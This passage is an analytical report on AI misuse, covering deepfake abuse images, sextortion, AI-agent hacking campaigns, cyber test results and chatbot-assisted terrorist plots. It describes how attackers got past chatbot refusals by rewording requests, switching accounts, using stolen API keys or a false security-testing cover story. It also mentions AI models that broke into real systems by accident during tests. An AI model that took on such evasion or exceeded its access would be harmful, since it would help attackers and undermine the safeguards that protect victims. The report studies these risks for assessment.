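The IWF's figures leave out adults, and there is much less evidence about them. In 2025 the FBI received 763 complaints of harassment or stalking that mentioned AI, but it did not publish how many concerned sexual images. A woman whose colleague has faked a nude picture of her may go to her employer, the website or the local police instead of the FBI, and never appear in a count of internet crime.

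Money is almost useless as a measure of this harm. The FBI recorded 214 AI-related complaints about crimes against children in 2025, with total losses of $9,866, less than a tenth of the average loss in a single investment fraud complaint.

The same problem appears in sextortion, where a blackmailer threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more of them. The FBI received over 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025 and passed more than 5,700 that involved minors to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. People under 20 made 11,316 reports and lost $1.3 million. People over 60 made about half as many reports but lost $14.9 million, about eleven times as much, mainly because teenagers have little money to hand over. A blackmailer who wants more pictures from a child may take no money at all, but the fear, shame and loss of control over the images can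 be just as bad.

The FBI does not record how many of the sextortion cases involved faked images. But AI removes what used to be the blackmailer's main obstacle, getting a real intimate picture by trickery or theft. A blackmailer can now fake one from an ordinary photograph on a school website, so a child who has never sent anyone a compromising picture can become a victim.

Some abusers edited photographs before AI, but doing it convincingly took skill and patience, and the results were usually still images rather than video. Now a teenager can do it in minutes with an app. Some companies sell such apps, and some governments are moving to ban them. Few of the pupils who fake pictures of their classmates this way would have learned to do it by hand, so most of the harm they do is uplift, unlike most of the harm from romance fraud.

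The effect of AI on adults who collect abuse material is less obvious, because they already had a vast supply. The IWF rightly rejects the idea that synthetic images would spare real children. On one hidden forum in December 2025, its analysts found 202 custom image models, some of which could reproduce the faces of known abuse victims, child actors and young athletes. The analysts sometimes know that a picture is synthetic only because they recognise the child from real abuse images and know that the scene never took place. The IWF also believes that such material makes abuse in person more likely, though this is harder to establish.

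## How much damage can a lone hacker or a small gang now do?

A few people have a better chance of causing a single very expensive event by hacking than by fraud. A hacker who breaks into one company can take the records of everyone it serves and may be able to completely stop it from operating, whereas a romance scammer has to win over each victim separately.

### From adviser to operator

Until 2025, most hackers who used AI seem to have used it for advice and carried out the break-ins themselves. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had AI do much more of the work. The criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software, to attack at least 17 organisations in about a month.

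The victims included a defence contractor, a financial institution, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious bodies. Claude searched for organisations that looked easy to enter, helped to break in, and helped decide which data to copy. It then went through the victims' financial records to work out how much they could pay, and wrote ransom notes that gave them two or three days. The criminal supplied standing instructions, including a cover story about authorised security testing. The criminal threatened to publish the data, and did not lock the victims' computers as extortionists often do.

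The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, well inside the small band. The cost of investigations and repairs would add to that.

The ShinyHunters affiliates whom Anthropic caught in 2026 reached far more organisations with each break-in, because some targeted software companies that hold data for other businesses. One affiliate broke into such a company and took data from about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another attacker broke into a different software supplier and took data from thousands of its customers. Claude sped up that attack by analysing the supplier's systems and building tools to copy data in bulk.

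These attacks were also fast. In one case the thieves went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another they used a single stolen credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In most of the hacking operations Anthropic described, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had taken.

Some of the attackers stole their victims' access keys for AI services and used them to run further attacks, in one case for about three weeks. The victim gets the bill, and the activity appears under the victim's name. This weakens account bans as a safeguard, because the developer first has to notice that an attacker is using a legitimate customer's account.

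Even with AI, these criminals did not get everything they wanted. A Russian-speaking extortionist who had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine software made for legitimate security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC added that they were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. If so, AI has so far mostly helped each attacker carry out more attacks, faster and at lower cost.

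### A hardened network for $168

The best models can do considerably more in tests than criminals are known to have done with AI. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an older AISI exercise, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI had deliberately left a way into the network, and the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's hardest test network so far, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped and the NCSC reviewed the design.

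| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly what a professional security tester might charge for an hour. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models worked without human help during the runs. They generated and tested hypotheses about where the network might be weak, and built tools as needed, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

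The test was easier than a real attack in several ways, though harder in others. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic defences, but no security staff were watching it or responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also describes a setup error that gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems and no real users. The models therefore had less to search, but they also had fewer ways in because there were no employees to deceive. They also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have.

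The lack of defenders in the test probably matters most. An attack that lasts 15 hours gives an alert security team time to notice and stop it, and the test cannot show whether the models would have escaped detection. But many of the organisations that criminals attack have nobody watching at night. For a parish church or a small clinic, a test without defenders is fairly realistic, and the test network was much better built than theirs.

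Results on real software were more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra a set of hacking challenges on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite".

Criminals cannot simply buy the version AISI tested. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and keeps the more permissive version for vetted security professionals. This protection is temporary if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on hacking, as AISI estimated in July. Anyone could then download a model of comparable ability between March and June 2027, counting from mid-November 2026. AISI cautioned that its estimate did not cover whether open models would reproduce the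 most recent jumps in ability, but they have broadly kept up since July.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

So far, AI has increased the number of known software flaws much more visibly than the damage from attacks. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November. VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks which flaws attackers use, attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

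Because that percentage held steady while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws also doubled, to about 1,400 from fewer than 700 the year before. But in early November British officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the discoveries, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). They may have been counting something else, such as the number of attacks, since attackers can use one flaw against a single company or against ten thousand, and neither count measures damage.

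Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone fixes them, and fixes come more slowly than discoveries. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected companies and researchers access to its Mythos models to search important software for flaws. Anthropic publishes a ledger of some of the results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared 37,966 findings with 217 fixes. In the two months to 2 November, the number of findings grew by nearly 12,000, while the ledger gained 15 fixes.

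The comparison is too harsh, because the 37,966 are candidates that a model produced. Outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). It is fairer to count only the flaws that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Of these, 4,866 still had no recorded fix, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), so maintainers had repaired about 4%. By the end of November, confirmed fixes had risen to 629, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

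The ledger also misses some repairs. It covers only open-source software, and *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may quietly patch what they find in their own products. VulnCheck itself traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed.

VulnCheck is still right that people have become the bottleneck. Anthropic admitted in October that it could not check its own findings fast enough, and it now sends some maintainers unverified reports in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Large projects can absorb more of this work than a volunteer with a day job can. The Linux kernel project alone patched over a thousand flaws in October.

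Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the number would also be low if the programme were working, because its purpose is to repair flaws before attackers find them. The ledger's 1,654 duplicates are more worrying, because VulnCheck thinks delays give other people time to find the same flaws, and some of those people could be criminals.

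### What an expensive attack looks like

Three attacks from before AI could run a break-in show what damage in the billions involves. The costs are rough estimates.

| Attack | Attacker | What it did | Cost | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | North Korean state hackers | Locked computers in about 150 countries, including those of English hospitals | Up to $4 billion | Moderate |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian military intelligence | Destroyed data at companies in Ukraine and around the world | About $10 billion | Border of moderate and large |
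| Change Healthcare, 2024 | A criminal gang | Halted a company that processes American medical payments | Up to $2.45 billion for its parent company | Moderate |

States carried out the first two, but the third shows that criminals could do billions of dollars of damage without AI agents. The figure for Change Healthcare comes from its parent company's finance chief, as reported by The Stack, and leaves out the losses of doctors and hospitals whose payments were delayed. The company paid a ransom of $22 million, less than a hundredth of what the attack cost its owner. Extortionists' earnings are therefore a poor guide to the damage they do, and the harm from the 2025 extortion campaign could exceed the $8.5 million calculated for it.

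All three attacks were expensive mainly because they stopped organisations from working. When someone copies a customer database, the victim has to pay for investigators, lawyers and perhaps compensation, but it can keep operating its ships or filling prescriptions.

Nobody has publicly documented an AI-enabled attack by criminals or hacktivists that cost as much as any of these three. The theft from thousands of organisations through one supplier may have reached the bottom of the moderate band. Anthropic gives no figure for the losses, but if, for example, 2,000 organisations lost an average of $50,000 each, the total would be $100 million.

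### Why hacking could be the first exception

Hacking is still the kind of misuse most likely to produce the first clear exception to the small-to-moderate estimate. An attacker who gets into a widely used supplier can reach thousands of organisations without recruiting anyone, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did. NotPetya began in a similar way, through a Ukrainian accounting program that many companies used. Its makers wanted to destroy data, whereas the affiliates wanted data they could sell or hold to ransom, which gave them good reason to leave their victims in business.

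The affiliates' motives may therefore have limited the damage more than their abilities did. At one energy company, they claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. If that was true, a hacker with a grudge, or criminals hired by a government, could have used the same access to do more than steal.

A gang could also cause a disaster by mistake. NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine and hit companies in Russia. A criminal who sends AI agents into systems he does not understand, with orders to take as much as they can, could shut down a hospital or payment network he meant only to rob.

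Small gangs have also lacked tools that AI may soon give them. WannaCry spread so widely because it used a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, and very few criminals could have built one themselves. GPT-6 Astra failed the elite challenges, which suggests that it still could not do the hardest work of this kind. But models that do original security research are getting closer to that level, and the next ones may pass. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

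Optimists reply that defenders have the same tools and usually get the best ones first. Defenders can also use these tools more thoroughly, since a company can give an AI agent its source code and a map of its network, while an outsider has to guess. For a few hundred dollars, a company could have a model attack its systems every month and repair whatever the model found. A software maker that fixes a flaw protects every customer who installs the update. Anthropic has repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which would have been a huge job without AI.

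The main weakness in this reply is that many customers install the update late or not at all. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating firm Moody's (Infosecurity Magazine, October 2026). Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes a victim's server, but a hospital that lets an agent change its live systems could lose access to patient records. Getting better at finding flaws also does little to stop intruders who use stolen passwords and exposed logins. Many get in this way, including the AI models that accidentally broke into real systems during tests in the summer of 2026.

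Defensive AI will probably protect large, well-staffed companies best and leave small organisations exposed. Most attacks on small organisations do limited damage, so the typical attack should stay small even if attacks become much more common. A gang has already carried out an attack that cost over $1 billion without using AI agents, so an AI-enabled attack on that scale would not be surprising in the next few years. To cost more than $10 billion, an attack would probably have to spread by itself, as NotPetya did, or halt a supplier that a whole industry depends on. Such suppliers are not always well defended or well known, and few Americans had heard of Change Healthcare before it stopped working.

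## Does AI make lone attackers more dangerous?

Someone who sets out to kill strangers usually gets only one attempt, whereas a hacker whose attack fails can try again the next day. Many would-be killers never get as far as an attempt. According to Cook's *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (2026), ten EU countries reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025. About half failed or were stopped by the authorities, and the 45 attacks killed six people in all. In the United States, ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counted 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots by extremists and people with grievances. The attacks killed 50 people, about four times as many as the year before. Totals this small can jump because of one event, such as the attack on January 1, 2025, when a man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people.

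Not all of these attackers acted alone, but the figures show the scale of the problem that AI might make worse.

### Plots that involved a chatbot

In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, which analyses twelve violent plots in Europe and North America that chatbots supported. It leaves out people who used AI only for propaganda. The paper opens with a recent arrest in Montreal, where police suspect a teenager of planning a school attack and allege that the teenager may have used AI to do so.

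ICCT has identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI since the start of 2025, or about six a year. The European Union and the United States together had about 120 attacks and disrupted plots in 2025, so a chatbot is known to have played a part in perhaps one in twenty. The comparison is rough because the counts are based on different definitions of a plot. The true share is surely higher, because a chatbot's role becomes known only if police find the chat records and someone makes them public, often at a trial much later.

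Plotters have used AI mainly to learn and to rehearse. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) draws on the pair's own database of that year's plots, in which people asked AI about explosives and avoiding detection, made pictures of the attack they had in mind, and refined their tactics in conversation with it. The known users have little else in common. One was a decorated American soldier, and another was a 16-year-old Finnish boy who spent months working on a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before he stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

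About a third of terrorism suspects arrested in the EU in 2025 were under 18. Teenagers ask chatbots about almost everything, so a young attacker's use of one is unsurprising and may have made no more difference to the attack than having a smartphone. Adults also use AI in ways that would not help them carry out an attack. According to the German broadcaster DW, the man suspected of starting the 2025 Palisades fire in Los Angeles had ChatGPT make images of burning cities and asked it who is legally responsible for a fire started by a cigarette.

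The largest published death toll needs the same caution. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), by the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, cites more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", linked to more than 70 deaths. Many of the victims might have died even if the attackers had not used AI. Some of the attackers also did not act alone. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) describes one of these cases, in which an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

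### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025, a special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to evade the police. He shot himself just before the explosion, which left several bystanders with minor injuries.

In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Records from an AI chat application show that he had used it to research powerful explosions, according to federal court documents quoted in My Privacy Blog's *The Dark Side of Conversational AI*. Three days after that research, an accomplice arrived at his house. Prosecutors accused the accomplice of supplying chemicals for the bomb.

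Both men could have asked a search engine much the same questions. Searching would have taken longer, and they would have had to decide which pages to trust, whereas a chatbot gives a single answer and then takes follow-up questions about the user's own plan. But saving a few hours makes little difference to someone prepared to spend weeks on an attack. The soldier also had military training, and the Palm Springs bomber had help from another person.

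AI would have mattered much more if it had corrected a mistake that would otherwise have made one of the bombs fail. It is hard to tell from chat records whether this happened, because nobody knows what the man would have done without the chatbot's answer. Neither attack killed anyone but the attacker. The far deadlier Oklahoma City bombing took place before most people had access to the internet or chatbots.

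### Researchers who posed as attackers

In a study by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help planning attacks. Eight of the ten assisted in more than half of their responses, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026).

Tech Against Terrorism ran a larger test, published in July 2026 and extended in October to more than 130 models. For the July version, it put almost 2,500 questions to 27 models, with no follow-ups or second attempts. Hadley (2026), the organisation's director, explains in *Guardrails Under Test* how the testers accounted for information that was already public. They ran equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded the difference between that and the models' answers.

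Press reports have given quite different failure rates for this benchmark, mainly because the two versions counted different things.

| Version | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | Responses that gave usable help beyond a web search | About a third |
| July | Responses that refused completely | 57% |
| July | Responses that opened with a refusal but then gave the content | 15% |
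| October | Models that failed | 60% |

In October a model failed if it gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scored below 90 out of 100, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model could therefore refuse hundreds of requests and still fail because of one answer. The rise from a third to 60% does not mean that models became less safe between July and October.

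Some summaries also misstate the figures. ICCT describes the July figure as a third of models, but it was a third of responses. *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*, from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, applies the October figure only to models with their safeguards removed. That can't be right, because all of those models failed, as Kitson reported in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (2026).

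In July the models refused about 80% of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives and about getting guns. This difference makes some sense, because nobody needs instructions to stab someone, while a home-made bomb can easily fail. It is harder to justify the models refusing only about a third of questions about improvised chemical weapons.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to get whole attack plans from chatbots instead of single answers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that these were the four most used platforms and that the investigators randomly assigned each one to a scenario. They asked two platforms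 for help with a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid.

All four platforms produced a plan that GAO judged feasible, with specific targets, times and methods, in under 12 hours each. Every time, the safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them. GAO found that the information was not new, but the platforms put it together in hours, while a person would have needed weeks or months.

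The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. These checks can show that a plan makes sense, but not that an angry novice could carry it out.

### From an answer to a death

Chatbots can often give usable help in these tests and still cause few deaths, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 people in a country begin planning an attack in a given year, and half of them consult a chatbot. If a third of those get usable help, that is about 33 people. Suppose a lack of information would otherwise have stopped one in ten of the 33, and half of those still fail for some other reason. AI would then have led to one or two extra attacks. The American attacks of 2025 killed an average of about 1.3 people each, so there would be about two extra deaths.

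If everyone who persisted got an answer, as the investigators did, the models would be three times as helpful, and the extra deaths would rise from two to about six. That is still a small number by the standards of terrorism. The estimate depends much more on how many people each attack kills. If AI enabled one more bombing on the scale of Oklahoma City, it would kill more people than all the other extra attacks combined.

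Lone attackers' plans usually fail because the attackers lose their nerve, lack practice, can't get materials or don't keep the plan secret. Advice helps with some of these problems much more than others, so how often a lack of information stops an attacker depends on which problems are most common.

Many people who talk about violence lose their nerve, and a chatbot that takes the plan seriously might do more than a manual to keep them going. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) mentions a man who talked to a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend about assassinating Queen Elizabeth. Police arrested him at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. Hadley argues that in cases like this, small encouragements add up over a long conversation, so no single answer needs to be decisive. Chatbots may also talk some people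 out of violence, but databases of plots do not include those people.

Practice is harder for AI to replace. Making a complicated weapon that works takes manual skill, and each trial uses up materials and may injure the builder or alert the neighbours. A chatbot helps more than a book because it can suggest why a test failed, as the Yemeni rocket builders asked Claude to do. Most lone attackers have nowhere to run such tests, though organised groups often do. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that, according to former members of Boko Haram, the group began using AI years ago.

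AI advice also does little to help an attacker get materials. A plotter who knows what he needs still has to buy it, and in many countries sellers must report suspicious purchases of chemicals that can be used to make bombs. Guns are easy to get in much of the United States with or without AI. Almost anyone can get a knife or a car, which is one reason attackers use them so often.

AI may help more with secrecy. Plotters often get caught because they ask another person for help and that person informs the police, or already works for them. Someone who asks a chatbot instead avoids that risk. In the July benchmark, models complied with about two-thirds of requests on a group of topics that included keeping an operation secret. But some attackers don't want secrecy. The Finnish boy sent a newspaper a manifesto that gave the date, the place and his intended targets, according to The Daily Wire's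 *The Next Radical Shooter May Have An AI Assistant*.

Researchers disagree about how much more dangerous AI makes attackers. Glazzard and colleagues argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without giving them new abilities, and that terrorists have always preferred cheap, simple and reliable tools. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, by contrast, argues that mass-casualty attacks have been rare because extremists lacked the ability, not the will, and that AI is narrowing the gap between the two.

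The first argument fits most of the known cases, in which the attacker used a familiar weapon and killed few people or none. The second fits a much smaller number of people who want to kill many and would need a weapon that is hard to make or use. A model that can repeatedly correct their mistakes could help them a great deal, especially if they hoped to spread a disease. Even the deadliest lone attacks with guns, bombs and vehicles have caused harm within the moderate band. One man killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, and another killed 86 with a truck in Nice in 2016.

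European security services have not yet seen a large change. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found the threat "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". However, most of those reports came out in 2025, so they offer little evidence about the models that plotters can use now.

### What plotters tell the chatbot

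AI can also make lone attackers easier to catch. A person planning an attack alone might once have told nobody, but some now describe their plans to a chatbot, and the company that runs it can read what they wrote. Glazzard and colleagues point out that these conversations may give the police a warning or evidence. In Las Vegas and Palm Springs, the conversations provided only evidence, after the bombs had gone off.

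Warning signs can go unreported, as one did before a shooting in Canada. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, some of them at a secondary school. Months earlier, OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account associated with the attacker for breaking its rules on violent content. The Daily Wire reported that OpenAI did not tell the police because the activity fell short of its threshold for an imminent threat. The attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI disclosed after the shooting.

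With hindsight the company should obviously have called the police, but a much lower threshold for reporting users would cause other problems. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would produce about 100,000 names, nearly all of them novelists, worried parents, angry teenagers and other harmless people. Human reviewers could shorten the list, but they would also dismiss some of the 90. If people learned that a chatbot might report them, some who wanted help with violent thoughts would stop confiding in it.

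Companies now have stronger reasons to report more. The family of a child wounded in Tumbler Ridge has sued OpenAI. In April 2026 Florida opened a criminal investigation into the company over accusations that ChatGPT advised the alleged gunman in a shooting at Florida State University, as Bond reported in *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT* (2026).

None of this would expose someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Hadley accepts that terrorists prefer cheap and simple tools, but argues that an open-weight model with its safeguards removed is both. According to Kitson, the only evidence Hadley's organisation has found so far of extremist organisations using these models is one extremist chatbot. That is only mildly reassuring, because a lone plotter's private use would probably stay unknown unless the police seized the computer.

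## What do terrorist groups gain from AI?

An organised group can use advice that most lone attackers could not, because it may have somewhere to test a bomb, people who can get materials, and fighters with years of practice. But it also needs the advice less, because its members already know how to kill people. Two works published on 10 July 2026 appear to give opposite answers about how much AI helps.

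### The case for modest gains

Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian make the sceptical case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. They argue that terrorist groups are cautious about technology because failure does them so much harm. A new kind of bomb that doesn't explode wastes scarce materials and embarrasses the group, and every test gives an intelligence agency another chance to find the people involved. The old methods also work. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

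Terrorist groups usually take up a technology once it is cheap and common. At its height, Islamic State used social media better than most governments did. In 2023, the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab. Byman and Subrahmanian expect groups to treat AI the same way, using ordinary chatbots and downloadable models to translate, research targets, write code and improve bombs.

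They expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors". Attackers will still panic or make stupid mistakes, and a chatbot can't supply the trust, money and experience that a complicated operation needs. In Universiteit Leiden's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), terrorism researcher Graig Klein similarly calls AI a "force multiplier" for abilities that groups already have.

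The 80% figure is a good reason to doubt that many groups will build exotic weapons, but it doesn't show that AI will add little, because a chatbot can also help people use guns and bombs. Groups also have less reason to be cautious about trying a chatbot than about developing a new weapon. A group that spends a year on a new weapon may lose everything it invested, but a chatbot subscription costs very little and the group can drop it if the answers are bad. The main risk to the group is that the company or an intelligence agency is reading its questions.

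Some armed groups are also more ambitious than this account suggests. The rocket builders in northern Yemen took the kind of technical risk that most groups avoid.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The other work was a study by Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who asked 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeastern Nigeria what they did with AI. She held 57 interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, speaking to most of them more than once. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes the study in detail.

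Former members of Boko Haram told Juelich that the jihadist movement used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State network, and JAS.

Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives visited ISWAP's camps several times to train selected commanders, and one session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports a former commander's account of one such workshop, where dozens of members watched a big screen while trainers they called "the white guys" showed them how to use chatbots. The laptops already had encryption software and VPNs, which hide a user's location. Different jihadist contacts also trained JAS.

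Both factions then set up specialist units behind the front line. Unit members put questions to the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and trained others. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Most ordinary fighters could not use the chatbots themselves and had to pass questions to a commander or the unit. Leaders restricted access to keep control, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026).

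Former members said they used AI at every stage of an operation. Before an attack, it helped them identify captured military equipment, repair weapons and make bombs more powerful. During an attack they sometimes asked how to adjust their tactics, and afterwards they asked what had gone wrong. One former fighter recalled an assault in which the group sent 200 men and lost 60, and said they had learned from AI that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20.

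ISWAP members asked AI how to make motorcycles jump, as they had seen in a film, so that they could cross trenches the Nigerian military had dug to protect its positions, a former member recounts in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The former member said that the fighters could jump the trenches the next time they attacked.

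Another former fighter told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI gives accuracy (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, Washington Examiner, 2026). The motorcycle training was still trial and error, and more than twice as many men died in it as learned to jump. The group may have cared less about these deaths than a normal army would.

A dedicated unit can also preserve knowledge when people die. Broekaert and Clarke describe in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* how Islamic State spent years improving its car bombs, but the bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers were dead. A chatbot could restore some of what those engineers knew, but only the part that people can write down. Their successors would still have to learn the rest by practice.

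### How the groups got past refusals

The chatbots sometimes refused to answer, but former members described this as a manageable nuisance. Trained users reworded requests, asked the foreign trainers for help, or switched accounts when a company blocked one. A refusal that might discourage an angry teenager is much less of an obstacle to a group that has technical support and can pay for subscriptions.

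The training may not have been necessary. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a test from around the same period in which testers tried 2,250 times to get useful answers from five AI platforms. They succeeded 50% of the time with wording meant to defeat the safeguards and 49% of the time without it. For questions about planning attacks, they succeeded 30% of the time.

Much of what the groups wanted also looked harmless. A safeguard that refused to explain motorcycle jumps, for example, would block many ordinary motorcyclists. But Juelich argues that the companies' safeguards should have stopped the requests about bomb design. Her interviews do not cover the newest safeguards, because most of the accounts concern 2023 and 2024 and only one reaches into 2025.

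Islamic State supporters have also begun to look for models that no company can monitor. Broekaert and Clarke found users of the group's main chat server recommending models that run on their own computers, because a company like OpenAI might report their questions to the police. One user said he had written code with such a model and called it flawless.

### What former members cannot know

Juelich's study is the best public evidence on how a terrorist group uses AI, but it does not measure how much AI improved the group's attacks or provide enough information to calculate how many more people died as a result. Juelich also does not claim that AI enabled any attack the group could not have carried out without it.

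Her interviewees were describing events from a year or more earlier, so they could be wrong about dates. They could also exaggerate how advanced their group was. Because leaders restricted access to the chatbots, some interviewees may have known only what commanders told them about the source of an order or a bomb design. Interviews with 27 people from two factions can show that a practice existed, especially where their accounts agree, but not how common it was across the movement.

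It is even harder to say what caused an improvement. A commander who has lost 60 of his 200 men has good reason to try a smaller force even without advice from ChatGPT. The motorcycle jump came from a film, a chatbot and a lot of practice, and nobody can say how much each contributed. The foreign operatives who taught the AI classes could presumably have taught tactics as well, so AI adds less than it would for a group with no outside help, although a chatbot, unlike a visiting expert, is available every day.

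The Delhi case has a different weakness, which is that the claim about AI is an allegation reported second-hand. In May 2026 India's National Investigation Agency filed a charge sheet over the explosion in Delhi the previous November. Byman and Subrahmanian, relying on another source, write that the charge sheet alleges the main accused learned from YouTube and ChatGPT how to make a rocket and mix its contents. They describe him as linked to al-Qaeda in the Indian Subcontinent.

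A charge sheet contains unproven allegations, which a court may reject. Even if this allegation is true, it concerns learning to make a rocket and does not establish that ChatGPT's advice was used in the device that exploded. The charge sheet also mentions YouTube, and if the man could learn from videos, he may not have needed a chatbot.

### Where the two accounts conflict

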